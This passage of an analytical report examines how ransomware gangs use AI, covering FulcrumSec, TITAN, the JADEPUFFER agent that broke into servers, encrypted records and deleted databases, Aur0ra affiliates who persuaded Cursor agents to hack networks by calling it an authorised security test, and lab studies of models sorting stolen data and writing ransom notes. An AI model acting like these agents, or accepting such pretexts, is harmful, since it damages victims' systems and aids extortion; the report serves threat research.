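But in its leak post, quoted in Information Age's *Ozempic maker Novo Nordisk hit with US$25m ransom*, the group admitted that 99% of what the models could do was "over our heads" and that it would need to consult experts to understand how valuable they were. Whatever the agents did, they hadn't given FulcrumSec a valuation it could defend to a pharmaceutical company whose scientists knew what the models were worth.

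According to FulcrumSec, Novo Nordisk talked to the group for several weeks, then went silent when the company disclosed the breach. Novo Nordisk reportedly refused to pay. The group published 264 gigabytes and said it was withholding personal data and files that could endanger factories or patients. Claims Journal (2026) reports that the group was also "exploring private sales" of some of the rest. *FulcrumSec leaks Novo Nordisk's alleged AI and ML ecosystem*, from Paubox, reports a second release containing 30 AI models, 70 datasets and about half a terabyte of microscope images.

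The $25 million demand is hard to explain as careful pricing. Novo Nordisk's annual sales run to tens of billions of dollars, so the demand was below 0.1% of revenue, far under the 1 to 3% that Black Basta aimed for. DataBreaches.net also reported that another gang demanded $50 million from the company over a smaller breach, which FulcrumSec said was unrelated.

In the Arup case, FulcrumSec justified its ransom with publicly available facts. It said the demand was less than 1% of Arup's annual revenue and less than the firm lost to fraud in 2024, when a deepfake video call tricked an employee into sending more than £20 million. WatchGuard's *FulcrumSec*, an entry in the security company's ransomware tracker, lists only one other known demand, $750,000 from an education business in Singapore. The amounts vary with the victim, but no source shows that a model chose them.

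### Whether FulcrumSec gets paid

Most of FulcrumSec's publicly known extortion attempts failed. Arup exchanged emails with the group and was later listed on its leak site. In February 2026, talks with youX, an Australian lending platform, broke down, and FulcrumSec published what it said were internal emails and court summonses, according to the risk-intelligence company Dataminr. A person or a program had gone through about 300 gigabytes of data and picked out documents that would embarrass the company. In September, FulcrumSec published customer and booking data from Manchester Airports Group after saying its demand had been rejected, according to *FulcrumSec Leaks Manchester Airports Group Customer and Booking Data* (Waqas, 2026).

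A list of published victims makes any gang look unsuccessful, though, because gangs commonly leave out or remove victims who pay. Uren says that FulcrumSec and DragonForce are both sometimes paid, and GuidePoint treats FulcrumSec as proof that a gang can collect a ransom without encrypting anything. Neither source names a payer or an amount. FulcrumSec has probably collected at least one ransom, but no public case connects a payment to its use of AI.

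### Lawyers who may not exist

DragonForce, a ransomware-as-a-service gang active since 2023, has claimed in negotiations and in advertisements for new affiliates that it employs legal counsel. GuidePoint Security considers this almost certainly false and believes the "lawyer" is an LLM.

The purpose is to make the victim believe that the gang knows which authorities the victim must notify and what a leak would cost it in court. This is extortion messaging, possibly supported by triage if a language model had read the stolen files. GuidePoint observed the gang's claim but inferred the use of an LLM, and it publishes less support for that inference than it does in the case of FulcrumSec. It argues that a criminal gang is unlikely to retain lawyers versed in international data law, and that a language model can easily sound like one. But a gang member with a search engine could also write a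 frightening paragraph about privacy fines, and a gang can claim to have a lawyer without having one or using a model. GuidePoint does not link any payment to the tactic.

Qilin, which by the second quarter of 2026 was listing more victims than any other gang, had already made a similar offer in June 2025. It advertised a button in its affiliates' control panel for calling in a lawyer. It promised a legal assessment of the stolen data and told affiliates that a lawyer's appearance in the chat could itself push up the ransom. Qilin presented these lawyers as people and didn't mention AI. The advertisement is evidence of what Qilin thought affiliates wanted, but it doesn't establish that a lawyer ever answered or that any victim paid because of one.

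Both gangs built on an old threat. Darktrace's *How ransomware gangs leverage security compliance* lists Babuk, a gang active in 2021, among those that used privacy rules against their victims. An LLM could make such a threat more detailed by naming the relevant laws, stating the notification deadlines and listing the files that trigger them.

*Ransomware's new AI tactic could inflate cyber claims* (Snape, 2026) reports that lawyers at the firm Kennedys have seen established gangs send victims analyses of the stolen data and the penalties it could bring. The lawyers believe these analyses were generated by AI. Arran Roberts, a partner, said they had become prominent only in the previous couple of months, and his colleague Alexandra O'Hare said the practice wasn't yet widespread.

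One analysis cited the maximum fines and ignored the kind of data involved and the mitigating factors that regulators normally consider. Under European privacy law the maximum is €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, and the penalty for most breaches is far lower. A victim's lawyer can correct the figure, but perhaps not in the first day or two, when investigators are still finding out what the attackers took.

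"We don't know how these reports have been produced," Roberts said. The gang might have worked from the stolen files or guessed from the kind of information such a company usually holds. If it guessed, the gang used AI only for messaging, not to sort the stolen data. The lawyers do not name the gang or report any payment.

The documents can also help the victim, because they reveal much more than a vague threat does. O'Hare said that references to particular folders give investigators a place to look and allow the company to prepare its notifications.

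### GLOBAL GROUP's chatbot

In June 2025 someone using the name "$$$" advertised a new ransomware-as-a-service brand, GLOBAL GROUP, on a Russian-language criminal forum. Picus Security, a company that simulates attacks to test defences, examined its software and servers and concluded that it was a rebrand of two older operations, Mamona RIP and Black Lock. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Group Uses AI Chatbot to Intensify Pressure on Victims* describes one new feature, an AI chatbot on the page where victims negotiated.

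The page showed a countdown and invited the victim to upload one encrypted file for free decryption, as proof that the gang could restore the rest. The chatbot handled the messaging, but affiliates could follow the conversation from their phones, set the deadline and step in, so they kept control of the terms. There is no sign that the chatbot read stolen files or set the ransom.

Picus argued that the chatbot saved affiliates work and kept talks going across languages and time zones when nobody was available to reply. Such a tool would clearly have helped Conti's negotiators, who were overloaded.

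This evidence is stronger than an advertisement because the researchers examined the operation's infrastructure and chat transcripts. In one negotiation, the demand was 9.5 bitcoin, then worth about $1 million. But Infosecurity Magazine doesn't explain how Picus knew that the chatbot used AI rather than a script of prepared replies, or which messages in the transcripts came from a person. The article therefore doesn't establish that the chatbot wrote the demand. Picus reported no payment.

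### TITAN's analysis engine

TITAN makes the largest claims of any gang. It appeared in April 2026 as a ransomware-as-a-service operation that practises double extortion. By late August it had listed 24 victims across ten countries, including ten victims in Italy. Cyber Security News' *Ransomware Gang Claims AI Can Analyze 700GB of Stolen Data Every Hour* (2026) summarises a study of the gang by Cyberxtron, a threat-intelligence company.

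The gang says it runs an AI platform on its own servers that sorts up to 700 gigabytes of stolen documents an hour. It claims the software separates financial, legal and personal files from trade secrets and correspondence, maps the links between people and companies, and finds the files whose exposure would do the most harm. The software supposedly checks them against more than 50 sets of privacy rules. TITAN also advertises ready-made notices to tax agencies, data-protection authorities and the press.

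TITAN also claims to automate ransom pricing. Analysts at Positive Technologies, a Russian security company, told Samusenko (2026), in *ИИ-вымогатели* ("AI extortionists"), that TITAN says its system calculates the largest ransom a victim could certainly afford and looks for signs of tax evasion, including undeclared revenue and false invoices. Such evidence would show that the company had more money than ZoomInfo's figures indicate and give its owners a reason not to call the police.

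TITAN claims that AI sorts its stolen data, sets its ransoms and writes its threats. Cyberxtron found no independent test of the platform, and the gang has published nothing that would let anyone test it. No source identifies a victim that paid because of the platform.

The claimed speed is easier to assess than the rest. At 700 gigabytes an hour, TITAN could get through the 395 gigabytes stolen from ZircoDATA in about 34 minutes. A program that checks file names, looks for keywords and samples a few pages could plausibly work at that rate. But if only 1% of the 700 gigabytes were text, a language model reading all of it closely would have to process more than a billion words an hour, or roughly 300,000 a second, which would take a large and expensive set of graphics processors. If TITAN's figure has any basis, the platform probably uses simple filters to discard most of the data and passes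 the rest to a language model.

A gang could easily build most of what TITAN describes from tools it can buy, but not a reliable way to tell what a victim will pay. Irina Mezheneva of the Russian security company Gazinformservice told Samusenko that tools for classifying documents and extracting facts from them are available and inexpensive, and that extortionists have adopted them, as have other organisations with too many files.

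### The Gentlemen's private discussion

The Gentlemen discussed building something similar, Positive Technologies told Samusenko. In chats that leaked from one of the gang's hosting providers, members talked about using their own neural networks to process stolen information and find the files that would put the most pressure on a victim.

The leak is better evidence of what the gang wanted than an advertisement would be, because people who think they are talking in private have less reason to impress anyone. But it shows only a discussion. DeGrazia (2026), in *SANS Stay Ahead of Ransomware August 2026*, reviews tools that researchers at Ransom-ISAC, an information-sharing group, found in the leaked material. She names programs for moving through networks, copying files to cloud storage and browsing anonymously, but no AI tool for sorting data. She lists only some of the tools, so the material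 could still include one.

The Gentlemen do collect ransoms, including a $190,000 settlement that Check Point Research found in the same leak, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that AI sorted the files in that case.

### Why criminals exaggerate

Exaggeration can work on each of a gang's audiences. A victim who believes a machine has already found its worst secrets may pay sooner. A journalist is more likely to write about a team of AI agents than about another leaked database. Buyers of stolen data want to hear that it is worth years of research.

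Affiliates may be the most important audience for TITAN. GuidePoint Security counted 91 active groups in the second quarter of 2026, the most it had ever recorded, and they compete for the same skilled intruders. TITAN offers affiliates 90% of each ransom. The Gentlemen, whose recruitment Krebs on Security calls aggressive, offer the same share, and Qilin offers 80 to 85%. When groups offer similar shares, an analysis engine or an on-call lawyer gives a newcomer another way to attract affiliates, and advertising the software costs nothing even if it doesn't work yet.

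TITAN advertises its AI, whereas DragonForce, if GuidePoint is right, passes its AI off as a human professional. Criminals have a reason to hide AI from victims, who would presumably be less frightened by a legal opinion they could have generated themselves.

Thomas Willkan of the security company Lab-1, who has followed FulcrumSec closely, told Claims Journal that the group is "usually quite legit" about its capabilities and claims. Victims ask for sample files, which keeps a gang fairly honest about what it stole, but they don't ask it to demonstrate its AI agents. A good record on thefts is therefore weak evidence that FulcrumSec describes its software accurately.

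Even claims of theft can be made up. After arrests disrupted ShinyHunters in the autumn of 2026, impostors used its name to advertise data supposedly from Bank of America, AT&T and Binance, including 335.9 million records from Binance alone. The security company Cyble called such claims "improbable", according to ThreatRoundup's *Cyble Sorts the Real ShinyHunters From the Copycats* (2026).

Criminals' promises about what will happen to stolen data are also unreliable. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) describes how a gang called Icarus stole customer records from the software company Klue in June 2026. Someone reportedly paid to have the data deleted, but a separate criminal group later turned out to have kept samples and the names of the affected companies.

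### What responders can't see

Responders, the firms that investigate attacks or negotiate for victims, know only about the victims who hire them. These tend to be organisations with insurance, lawyers or enough money for specialist help. A small business that quietly pays or ignores the message never enters the records. GuidePoint says it has repeatedly seen both of the AI uses it describes in negotiations, but it doesn't give the number of cases or the total it examined. Its cases can show that these uses occur, but not how common they are.

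Responders are also more likely to notice AI when it improves the work of unskilled criminals than when it saves skilled ones time. GuidePoint noticed FulcrumSec's use of AI because the analysis seemed too good for the group. An expert gang that used the same model to work faster would produce analysis of the expected quality and raise no suspicion.

Much of the coverage also relies on very few observations. Uren concludes that technically minded gangs use AI to hack while sophisticated ones use it to negotiate. FulcrumSec fits this idea well, since the group breaks in by simple means and puts its effort into gaining leverage over victims. But Uren relies on GuidePoint for what happened inside the negotiations. The articles about TITAN ultimately depend on TITAN's own advertising, however many companies have repeated it.

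The companies repeating these claims have something to sell. GuidePoint recommends that victims use trained negotiators, and the Positive Technologies analyst who warned about AI extortion recommended two of his employer's products in the same statement. RUSI's *Beyond the Hype*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, criticises security marketers for announcing an AI revolution in cybercrime that hasn't yet happened. But GuidePoint describes modest improvements to existing methods and says that novel uses remain rare, which suggests it isn't just trying to frighten customers.

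A negotiator may not be on the victim's side. In October 2026 it emerged that American investigators suspected a ransomware negotiator of helping ShinyHunters run an extortion site that the group used against nearly 100 organisations (Waqas, 2026, *US Ransomware Negotiator Suspected of Helping ShinyHunters Extort Victims*). A suspicion about one person doesn't discredit the profession, but negotiations are confidential, so outsiders usually have to take a negotiator's account on trust.

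## Attacks in which AI did the breaking in

FulcrumSec breaks in by simple means and appears to use AI only on the stolen data. Several other criminals instead used AI to get into networks or move around inside them, and there is little sign that it helped them sort files, set a ransom or talk to a victim. A few of them are not known to have made any money, while others belonged to gangs that already knew how to get paid.

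### JADEPUFFER

In late June 2026 Sysdig, a cloud security company, recorded an attack in which an AI agent got into one server, used it to reach another, wrecked the databases there and left a ransom note. Sysdig named the operator JADEPUFFER. In *JADEPUFFER*, Clark (2026) calls this the first documented case of "agentic ransomware", meaning extortion that a language model runs from start to finish.

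The agent entered through Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, using a flaw that had been public for more than a year. It searched the machine for passwords and access keys, then attacked the operator's real target, a company's production database server. It ran more than 600 separate pieces of code. When it couldn't log in to an account it had created, it worked out the likely cause and issued a fix within 31 seconds. Clark takes this speed, and the running commentary the agent left in its code, as evidence that no person was typing the commands.

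The agent was much worse at extortion. It encrypted 1,342 configuration records with a random key, deleted the originals and left a note with a Bitcoin address and an email address. But its code displayed the key once and never saved it or sent it anywhere, so Clark concludes that even a victim who paid couldn't have recovered the records. The agent did read the output of its own commands, so the operator's logs might still contain the key, but nothing suggests that the operator planned for this.

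The agent then deleted whole databases. In its comments, it called them "High-ROI" and said it had already backed them up to another server. This was a crude kind of data triage, in which the agent chose to destroy the databases it judged most valuable. Clark found no evidence of a backup. If there was none, the operator had no data to sell back to the victim or publish.

Bitcoin's developer documentation uses the address in the ransom note as an example, so the model may have reproduced it from its training data. But the address is also a working wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin, and someone moves each deposit out at once. Clark can't tell whether the agent made up the payment details, in which case a stranger collects the deposits, or the operator supplied a wallet they controlled. The note as Clark published it doesn't name an amount, so a victim would have had to write and ask.

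A person did more of the work than the phrase "agentic ransomware" suggests. In *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*, Clark told CyberScoop that someone had chosen the victim, set up the servers behind the attack and pointed the agent at its target. The agent also logged in to the database with a password it hadn't found during the attack, so the operator probably had it from an earlier theft.

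The operator returned within weeks. Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER evolves*, identifies them by the email address, which was the same in both ransom notes. This time the agent tried to deploy an encryption program built to target trained AI models and their training data. The program encrypted its keys so that only the holder of the matching private key could recover them, which meant the operator could now restore a paying victim's files. The new note set a seven-day deadline and promised payment instructions by email, but again gave no amount.

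The program could not copy data out, and Clark saw no sign of theft or of a leak site. Clark estimates that rebuilding a single model can cost a company between $75,000 and $500,000, which would be a sensible starting point for a ransom. There is no evidence that the operator or the agent made this calculation.

### Two lone hackers

Uren groups JADEPUFFER with two earlier cases. In one, a single hacker breached nine Mexican government agencies within weeks, with help from several language models. In the other, a person in Ethiopia breached at least 14 companies in partly automated attacks. Uren says both attackers did very well at hacking but struggled to turn their access into cash.

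Uren doesn't say whether the hacker who attacked the Mexican agencies also had a model read the stolen records. The case would count against the value of AI triage if a model sorted the records and the hacker still earned little, but it isn't evidence either way if no model read them. Uren also doesn't say what either hacker demanded, from whom, or whether a person or a model wrote the messages.

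### Gangs that already knew how to get paid

FortiBleed was an AI-driven campaign in June 2026 that harvested login details later used in data extortion attacks. Uren reports that it has links to two ransomware groups, INC and Lynx, and thinks they plan to hack more companies because fewer victims now pay. In Uren's account, AI's role in FortiBleed was to help the gangs get into more companies. Payment records are a better guide than the gangs' plans to whether more access brings in more money.

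In October 2026, the threat-intelligence company SOCRadar described exposed servers belonging to affiliates of INC and The Gentlemen in *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware* (2026). It calls what it found an "AI-driven intrusion ecosystem". The Gentlemen's members had talked privately about using neural networks to sort stolen data, so people around the gang were interested in AI for both intrusion and extortion, but the evidence for intrusion is firmer. Marchive's *Ransomware : un affidé Rhysida s'est également mis à l'IA* (2026) reports that the number of ransomware brands whose affiliates attack with AI is still growing, and added the Rhysida gang to the list on 30 November.

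Aur0ra, also spelled Aurora, is a double-extortion gang. Vali Cyber, a security company, cites public trackers that list 33 claimed victims since April 2026. One of the gang's affiliates left a home directory open to anyone on the internet. CloudSEK's *Caught in 4K* (2026) describes the contents, which included attack tools, a history of typed commands, the encryption program and chat logs from Cursor, an AI coding assistant. The affiliate had compromised more than 20 organisations in nine countries and gained deep access to 17 of them.

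Gambit Security, another company that studied the affiliate's exposed files, examined six weeks of Cursor sessions from April and May. OODA Loop's *Ransomware Operator Ran Cursor Agent Inside Ten Victim Networks* reports that the operator used the agent for hands-on hacking inside ten organisations. It adds that Reuters reported at least seven confirmed breaches. *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations* (Coker, 2026) lists reconnaissance and exploiting weaknesses among the agent's tasks.

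Sophos, a security company, recovered Cursor records in late August and separated the agents' work from the people's. *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work* (Markovic, 2026) summarises the company's findings. People got into each network first, then gave the agents login details, a target and an objective. They told the agents the work was an authorised security test, much as the operator of GTG-2002 had told Claude. The agents mapped the network, looked for passwords and moved from machine to machine with little supervision. People deployed the ransomware. In some networks the agents gained administrative control, and three of those victims later appeared on the leak site.

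Two of the agents' tasks came close to extortion work. One operator asked an agent to find the victim's backup servers, and a victim that loses its backups is under more pressure to pay. The agents also searched documents and shared folders for passwords, which means opening many of the files someone sorting stolen data would open. An operator could have asked the agents to look for insurance policies too, but Markovic doesn't mention anyone doing so.

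Aur0ra's affiliate did get paid. CloudSEK used a key from the encryption program to read a finished negotiation, which included a demand, a deadline tied to publication and a settlement. It then traced the money with TRM Labs, a company that analyses cryptocurrency payments. CloudSEK reports no use of AI in the negotiation. It withholds the victim's identity, so outsiders can't tell whether Cursor was used in that break-in.

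People also seem to have negotiated how to divide the proceeds. The affiliate and the core group split the money differently in each payment CloudSEK examined, with splits ranging from 21/79 to 46/54. CloudSEK's contacts said affiliates negotiate their share for each victim, based partly on the size of the ransom.

The evidence for AI is thinner in an attack on a group of British schools by an affiliate of 3AM, another ransomware gang. In *3AM Hits European Schools*, published by the security company Bitdefender in November 2026, Baciu infers the use of a language model mostly from timing. When a command failed, the next attempt came 40 to 101 seconds later, whether the attacker had changed one word or rewritten the whole command. Moving on to a new task took minutes. This pattern would fit a person choosing each step and a model handling the retries.

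The attacker also sent the schools' backup software a request that didn't match the manufacturer's manual, a typical error for a model writing from memory. Much of the work Baciu attributes to the model was fiddly configuration, connecting one school's network to another's so that the attacker could reach both. This division of labour is Baciu's interpretation. The signs of AI all come from the intrusion, and they don't show who read the schools' data or decided what to demand for it.

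The table sets out who did what in each case. A dash means that there is no evidence either way.

| Case | Breaking in and moving around | Encryption | Sorting data | Price and negotiation | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JADEPUFFER, June 2026 | AI, against a target a person chose | AI | AI ranked databases, then deleted them | AI left the note, which named no amount | None known |
| JADEPUFFER, July 2026 | AI | AI, with a purpose-built program | No sign of theft | Note gave an email address and no amount | None known |
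| Mexican agencies | Person with several models | – | – | – | Hacker struggled to make money |
| Companies breached from Ethiopia | Person, partly automated | – | – | – | Hacker struggled to make money |
| FortiBleed (INC, Lynx) | AI-driven harvesting of logins | – | – | – | – |
| INC and The Gentlemen servers | AI-driven | – | – | – | – |
| Aur0ra | Person got in, AI did much of the rest | Person | – | Affiliate, with no AI reported | At least one |
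| 3AM | Probably a person choosing steps and a model retrying | – | – | – | – |

### Why the lone operators failed

The failures could mean that AI has made breaking in much easier while getting paid is as hard as ever. If so, criminals would gain most from help with extortion, because an attack earns nothing unless every stage works. As a made-up example, if a hacker using AI stole data in 80% of attempts but only 2% of those victims paid, 1.6% of attempts would earn money. Stealing data in every attempt would raise this to only 2%, while getting 10% of victims to pay would raise it to 8%. A hacker who breaches nine agencies and can't make money from them is in roughly this position.

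AI is the solution, though, only if the lone operators lacked something it can provide. JADEPUFFER needed a saved key, a copy of the data and a price, all of which a more careful model could have supplied. It also needed victims to trust it, but Clark found no earlier trace of the email address in threat databases or victims' forums, so a victim had no way to check whether this person released files after payment. A model can't give the operator a record of keeping promises, however convincing the promises it writes. An affiliate gets such a record from a gang, along with a leak site and somewhere to negotiate.

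The other explanation is that these operators were beginners. Aaron Walton of the security company Expel took this view of JADEPUFFER. Expel's *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (2026) calls the operator "distinctly unskilled", citing the missing keys and the lack of a Bitcoin address. The second point is weak because the note contained a working address, which may have been the operator's own. But the second attack supports Walton's general view. The operator fixed the encryption within weeks, so the lost key was a mistake and not a lasting obstacle. Aur0ra's affiliate used AI in much the same part of the attack but could also use a gang's leak site and negotiation page, and at least one victim paid.

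Inexperience doesn't fully explain the failure, because the agent was supposed to make up for it. During the break-in it did, diagnosing its own errors faster than an expert could. But during the extortion it discarded the encryption key and destroyed the data it was holding to ransom. After the first attack, the threat-intelligence company ZeroFox blamed the technology, arguing that autonomous agents' code was unreliable and likely to produce broken extortion demands. Sysdig couldn't see JADEPUFFER's instructions to the agent, so nobody outside the operation can say how much of the failure came from the model and how much from a careless request.

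For JADEPUFFER, inexperience is the better explanation. Its worst error was a programming mistake, and it never reached a dispute over price, where a better negotiator would have helped. Uren gives too little detail about the Mexican and Ethiopian cases to show which explanation fits them. Careless criminals may also be easier to catch, in which case the known cases would include too many beginners and leave out any skilled criminal who used AI to break in and then collected payment quietly.

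### What investigators can see

In the table, most of the AI activity is in the intrusion column and most of the dashes are in the columns to its right. This is partly because investigators look at the victim's machines, where the break-in happens. Those machines record logins, commands and changed files, often to the second. Baciu could time the 3AM attacker's retries because the schools' computers had logged them. JADEPUFFER's agent left its reasoning in the code it ran, where Sysdig could read it.

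Once an attacker has copied the files out, the rest of the work happens on machines the victim doesn't own. The attacker can have a model summarise the stolen files and draft a ransom note without touching the victim's network again, so the victim sees only the finished message. ZircoDATA couldn't have told from its own logs whether Black Basta spent the two weeks after the theft reading files, running software over them or doing nothing.

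Uneven detection can badly distort a count of cases. Suppose criminals use AI for intrusion in 100 attacks and for sorting data in another 100, and investigators notice half of the intrusion cases and one in twenty of the sorting cases. They would report 50 cases of AI intrusion and five of AI sorting, and readers would conclude that AI intrusion was ten times as common as AI sorting. Nobody has measured the real detection rates.

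Even investigators with access to a victim's network can find it hard to confirm that an attacker used AI. Sophos' *Fake AI, real malware* reviewed the company's cases from the year ending June 2026, among clients whose systems it monitors. Staff had tagged 86 cases as involving AI, and a closer look confirmed hostile AI activity in 34 of them. Bitdefender had no access to the 3AM attacker's computer, so Baciu can't say which model the attacker used, or even whether a person was copying commands back and forth by hand.

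Investigators sometimes see the attacker's side, as Anthropic did in GTG-2002. Criminals also leave servers open, as affiliates of Aur0ra, INC and The Gentlemen did. The Aur0ra case is the most useful check on the bias because CloudSEK had both the affiliate's files and a complete negotiation. If AI had been central to this affiliate's extortion, those records would probably contain some trace of it. CloudSEK reports AI use only in planning attacks, which is moderate evidence that the affiliate handled the extortion without it.

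It is only moderate because the logs come from Cursor, a tool for programmers. An affiliate who wanted help with a victim's accounts could have pasted them into a chatbot in a web browser, and Cursor's logs wouldn't show that.

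## Laboratory experiments on sorting stolen data and writing ransom notes

Researchers who plant secret documents know how many there are to find, so they can measure how well an AI model sorts stolen data. Nobody investigating GTG-2002 or Aur0ra could do that. Several experiments have measured sorting, though mostly the easier parts of it. One has loosely tested how well models write extortion messages, and there appears to be no published test of how well they set ransoms.

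Precision is the share of flagged items that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant items that are flagged. Suppose a gang steals 10,000 documents, of which 100 would damage the victim. If a program flags 80 documents and 60 of them are damaging, its precision is 75% (60 of 80) and its recall is 60% (60 of 100). Raising one usually lowers the other. For example, a program that flags all 10,000 documents has perfect recall but a precision of only 1%.

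Low precision means a gang has to spend time reading wrongly flagged files, or makes an empty threat if nobody checks them. Low recall probably matters less to a gang than to a lawyer or auditor, because a few frightening documents may be enough for a ransom note.

### Passwords and an affair in the Enron emails

In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) used about half a million emails as a stand-in for stolen company mail. The emails were sent and received by 150 employees of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. The researchers first searched them for passwords, credit card numbers and Social Security numbers, comparing language models with Google's Sensitive Data Protection, a conventional tool that companies use to find such details before they leak.

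The conventional tool found slightly more than 300 passwords, with a precision just under 70%. A language model found over 600, with a precision above 95%. Its recall was therefore at least about twice the tool's, however many passwords the emails contained.

The model also cost far more. The conventional tool processed all the emails for $1.50, while the cheapest suitable models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, cost roughly $60 to $100. A criminal would pay the difference only if each extra find were worth more than the extra cost divided by the number of extra finds. Carlini and colleagues put this break-even value at $0.40 for a password and $4.48 for a credit card number. The rounded figures give a slightly lower value for passwords, 20 to 33 cents each, based on an extra $58.50 to $98.50 for about 300 more passwords. The calculation assumes that a person can discard false alarms at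 no cost, which favours the conventional tool because it raises many more of them.

Passwords are a poor proxy for what an extortionist wants. Carlini and colleagues point out that people email them less often than they did in 2002. A stolen password also mainly helps a criminal break into something else, and a company can make it useless by changing it. The paper's best-measured result is therefore about sorting that belongs largely to the intrusion phase.

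In a test closer to blackmail, the researchers divided the emails into 150 overlapping sets, one for each employee, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to describe the people each employee wrote to. In one options trader's emails, the model identified a woman who was apparently his wife, since they discussed groceries and errands, and a colleague with whom he flirted and arranged secret meetings. It concluded that he was having an affair, and Carlini and colleagues say it was right. A keyword search would probably have missed the affair, because the model had to compare two sets of fairly ordinary messages to find it.

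Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model that could reliably spot the affair. Running it on all the emails would have cost several thousand dollars, perhaps $20 or more per employee. That is a small expense for a gang demanding $400,000 from a company, but a lot for a criminal who hopes to blackmail ordinary people at random.

The affair is also only one example of the model finding a secret. Nobody had a list of every secret in the emails, so the test can't show what share of them the model found, and Carlini and colleagues don't report how often it produced false accusations.

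### Other languages, scans, recordings and photos

Gangs steal from companies in many countries, so Carlini and colleagues translated 1,000 Enron documents, half of them containing passwords. They say they used ten languages but name only nine. The conventional tool did about as well in French, German, Russian and Spanish as in English. It found 233 passwords in Japanese, about 100 fewer than in English, and only 21 each in Arabic, Bengali and Mandarin. The language model's count varied by no more than 6% across languages.

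Conventional tools also performed poorly on scanned documents. In March 2025 the American government released 83,741 scanned pages about the assassination of President Kennedy, some of them handwritten. A model identified 767 possible Social Security numbers, of which the researchers confirmed 708, a precision of 92.3%. Tesseract, a popular program for turning images into text, transcribed 369 of the numbers correctly, and the conventional search tool recognised 142 in Tesseract's output. Tesseract's score counts only numbers that the model had already found, which favours the model somewhat. The model also refused to transcribe 1,067 of the images.

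The audio test shows the saving in labour most clearly. Carlini and colleagues gave a Gemini model 680 recordings of Enron's business calls and meetings, about 23 hours of audio, and asked it to rate how damaging each one was. It found three discussions that clearly incriminated the company, including one in which staff arranged to invent a reason for shutting down equipment. The job cost at most $15, while a person would have needed about three working days just to listen. But nobody listened to all the recordings to check what the model had missed.

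One of the researchers also supplied 540 phone photos from 2024. An open-source model described each photo and Claude summarised the descriptions. The two models recovered relatives' names, birth dates and addresses, a record of the owner's travels, and medical information from a scanned invoice. One person's photos can't represent everyone's, but they are the kind of mixed personal material found on a stolen phone.

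The models did much worse on images from the public web. The researchers took a million at random from LAION, a collection of five billion, and asked a model to find sensitive ones. It flagged 210 as containing sensitive financial information. On inspection, 187 were harmless, such as stock photos of mock credit cards, and only 12 contained real financial details, a precision of under 6%. At about a cent per image, each real find cost more than $800.

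Precision was low mostly because the secrets were so rare. The model wrongly flagged only about one image in 5,000, but in a million images that produced 198 false alarms, compared with 12 real finds. A company's files contain more secrets than random web pictures do, so a gang should get better precision than this. But precision would still be low when searching for something very rare, such as one incriminating memo in a terabyte of files.

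Carlini and colleagues argue that criminals can tolerate errors, because a method that fails 10% of the time loses only 10% of its value. This argument fits an attack on thousands of people, most of whom the criminal never expected to pay, better than a negotiation with one company, where the gang could lose its credibility over a single invented document.

### Ransomware 3.0

Carlini and colleagues suggested that a model could tailor a ransom to the contents of a computer, but they didn't have one write a threat or set an amount. *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype, built at New York University, that does use a model to write the ransom note. The prototype carries instructions in ordinary language instead of ready-made malicious code. Once on a machine, it sends them to a language model, which writes code for the prototype to run. The model surveys the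 machine, picks out sensitive files and chooses whether to copy, encrypt or destroy them, then writes the note.

The researchers did 30 runs, ten each on a home computer, a company server and an industrial controller. Each machine held between 200 and 500 files, including ten sensitive files the researchers had planted. They tested two OpenAI models that anyone can download, GPT-OSS-20B and the larger GPT-OSS-120B.

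The smaller model found 63% of the planted files and the larger one 69%, a measure of recall that Raz and colleagues call accuracy. Both models did best on the home computer, finding 78% and 83%. On the industrial controller they found only 38% and 48%, perhaps because a configuration file can be vital to a factory without looking private.

The paper does not report precision, so the models may also have flagged many harmless files. A model that flagged 70 files, seven of them sensitive, would score 70% here with a precision of only 10%.

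The test was also easier than it sounds. The models chose from a list of files, judging them by type, name and location before opening any. Some of the planted files had names indicating that they contained Social Security numbers or exported passwords, and the harmless ones included a picture of a cat. Searching for a dozen obvious words might have found many of the planted files, but the researchers didn't try this. The test was closer to Conti's list of folder headings than to Claude's work in GTG-2002.

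Two sets of results in the paper contradict each other. One table gives the percentage of runs in which each task succeeded, and the text defines success at finding files as identifying all ten. The larger model's reported 100% success rate on the industrial controller would therefore require a recall of 100%, but another table puts its recall at 48%. The smaller model's reported 70% success rate on the controller would require a recall of at least 70%, but its recall was 38%.

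The researchers probably counted success more loosely than they said. In one run they describe in detail, the model found nine of the ten files, but they list reading the files' contents as the only task that failed. The recall figures are the safer guide to how well the models sorted the files.

The larger model had most trouble with reading the files' contents. It often refused, on the grounds that the request would expose private data, and succeeded in only 20% of runs on the home computer, 10% on the server and 40% on the controller. The smaller model never refused and succeeded in at least 90% of runs on every machine. A criminal choosing between them would have had to weigh the larger model's better judgement about which files mattered against its frequent refusals to read them.

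These refusals undermine the claims about ransom notes. Raz and colleagues say that both models consistently wrote accurate, personalised notes and that every run produced a successful one. But in the run they describe in detail, the larger model refused to read the files, so the note wasn't personalised. It failed at the same task in about three-quarters of its runs. In those runs it could presumably still mention file names, but it would have had little information about their contents.

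The researchers did their own evaluation of the notes, which was only qualitative. They did not compare the notes with ones written by criminals or show them to people in the position of a victim. The study by Raz and colleagues did not cover negotiation or payment.

The smaller model wrote the one published ransom note, which is addressed to a fictional home user. It lists her bank statements, mortgage agreement, passport scan and prescription history, and gives her 48 hours to pay. Its claim to have encrypted her computer was probably false, because the models chose only to copy files in the home computer runs.

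The note is a rare laboratory example of a model setting a ransom. The demand is for 0.75 bitcoin, given as about $25,000. GLOBAL GROUP's demand of 9.5 bitcoin was worth about $1 million in June 2025, and 0.75 bitcoin would be nearly $80,000 at that rate. The model apparently used an old exchange rate, which made its dollar figure about a third of the June 2025 value. There is no sign that it based the amount on the victim's bank statements, and because the victim was invented, there was no correct amount to compare it with.

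### What triage costs now

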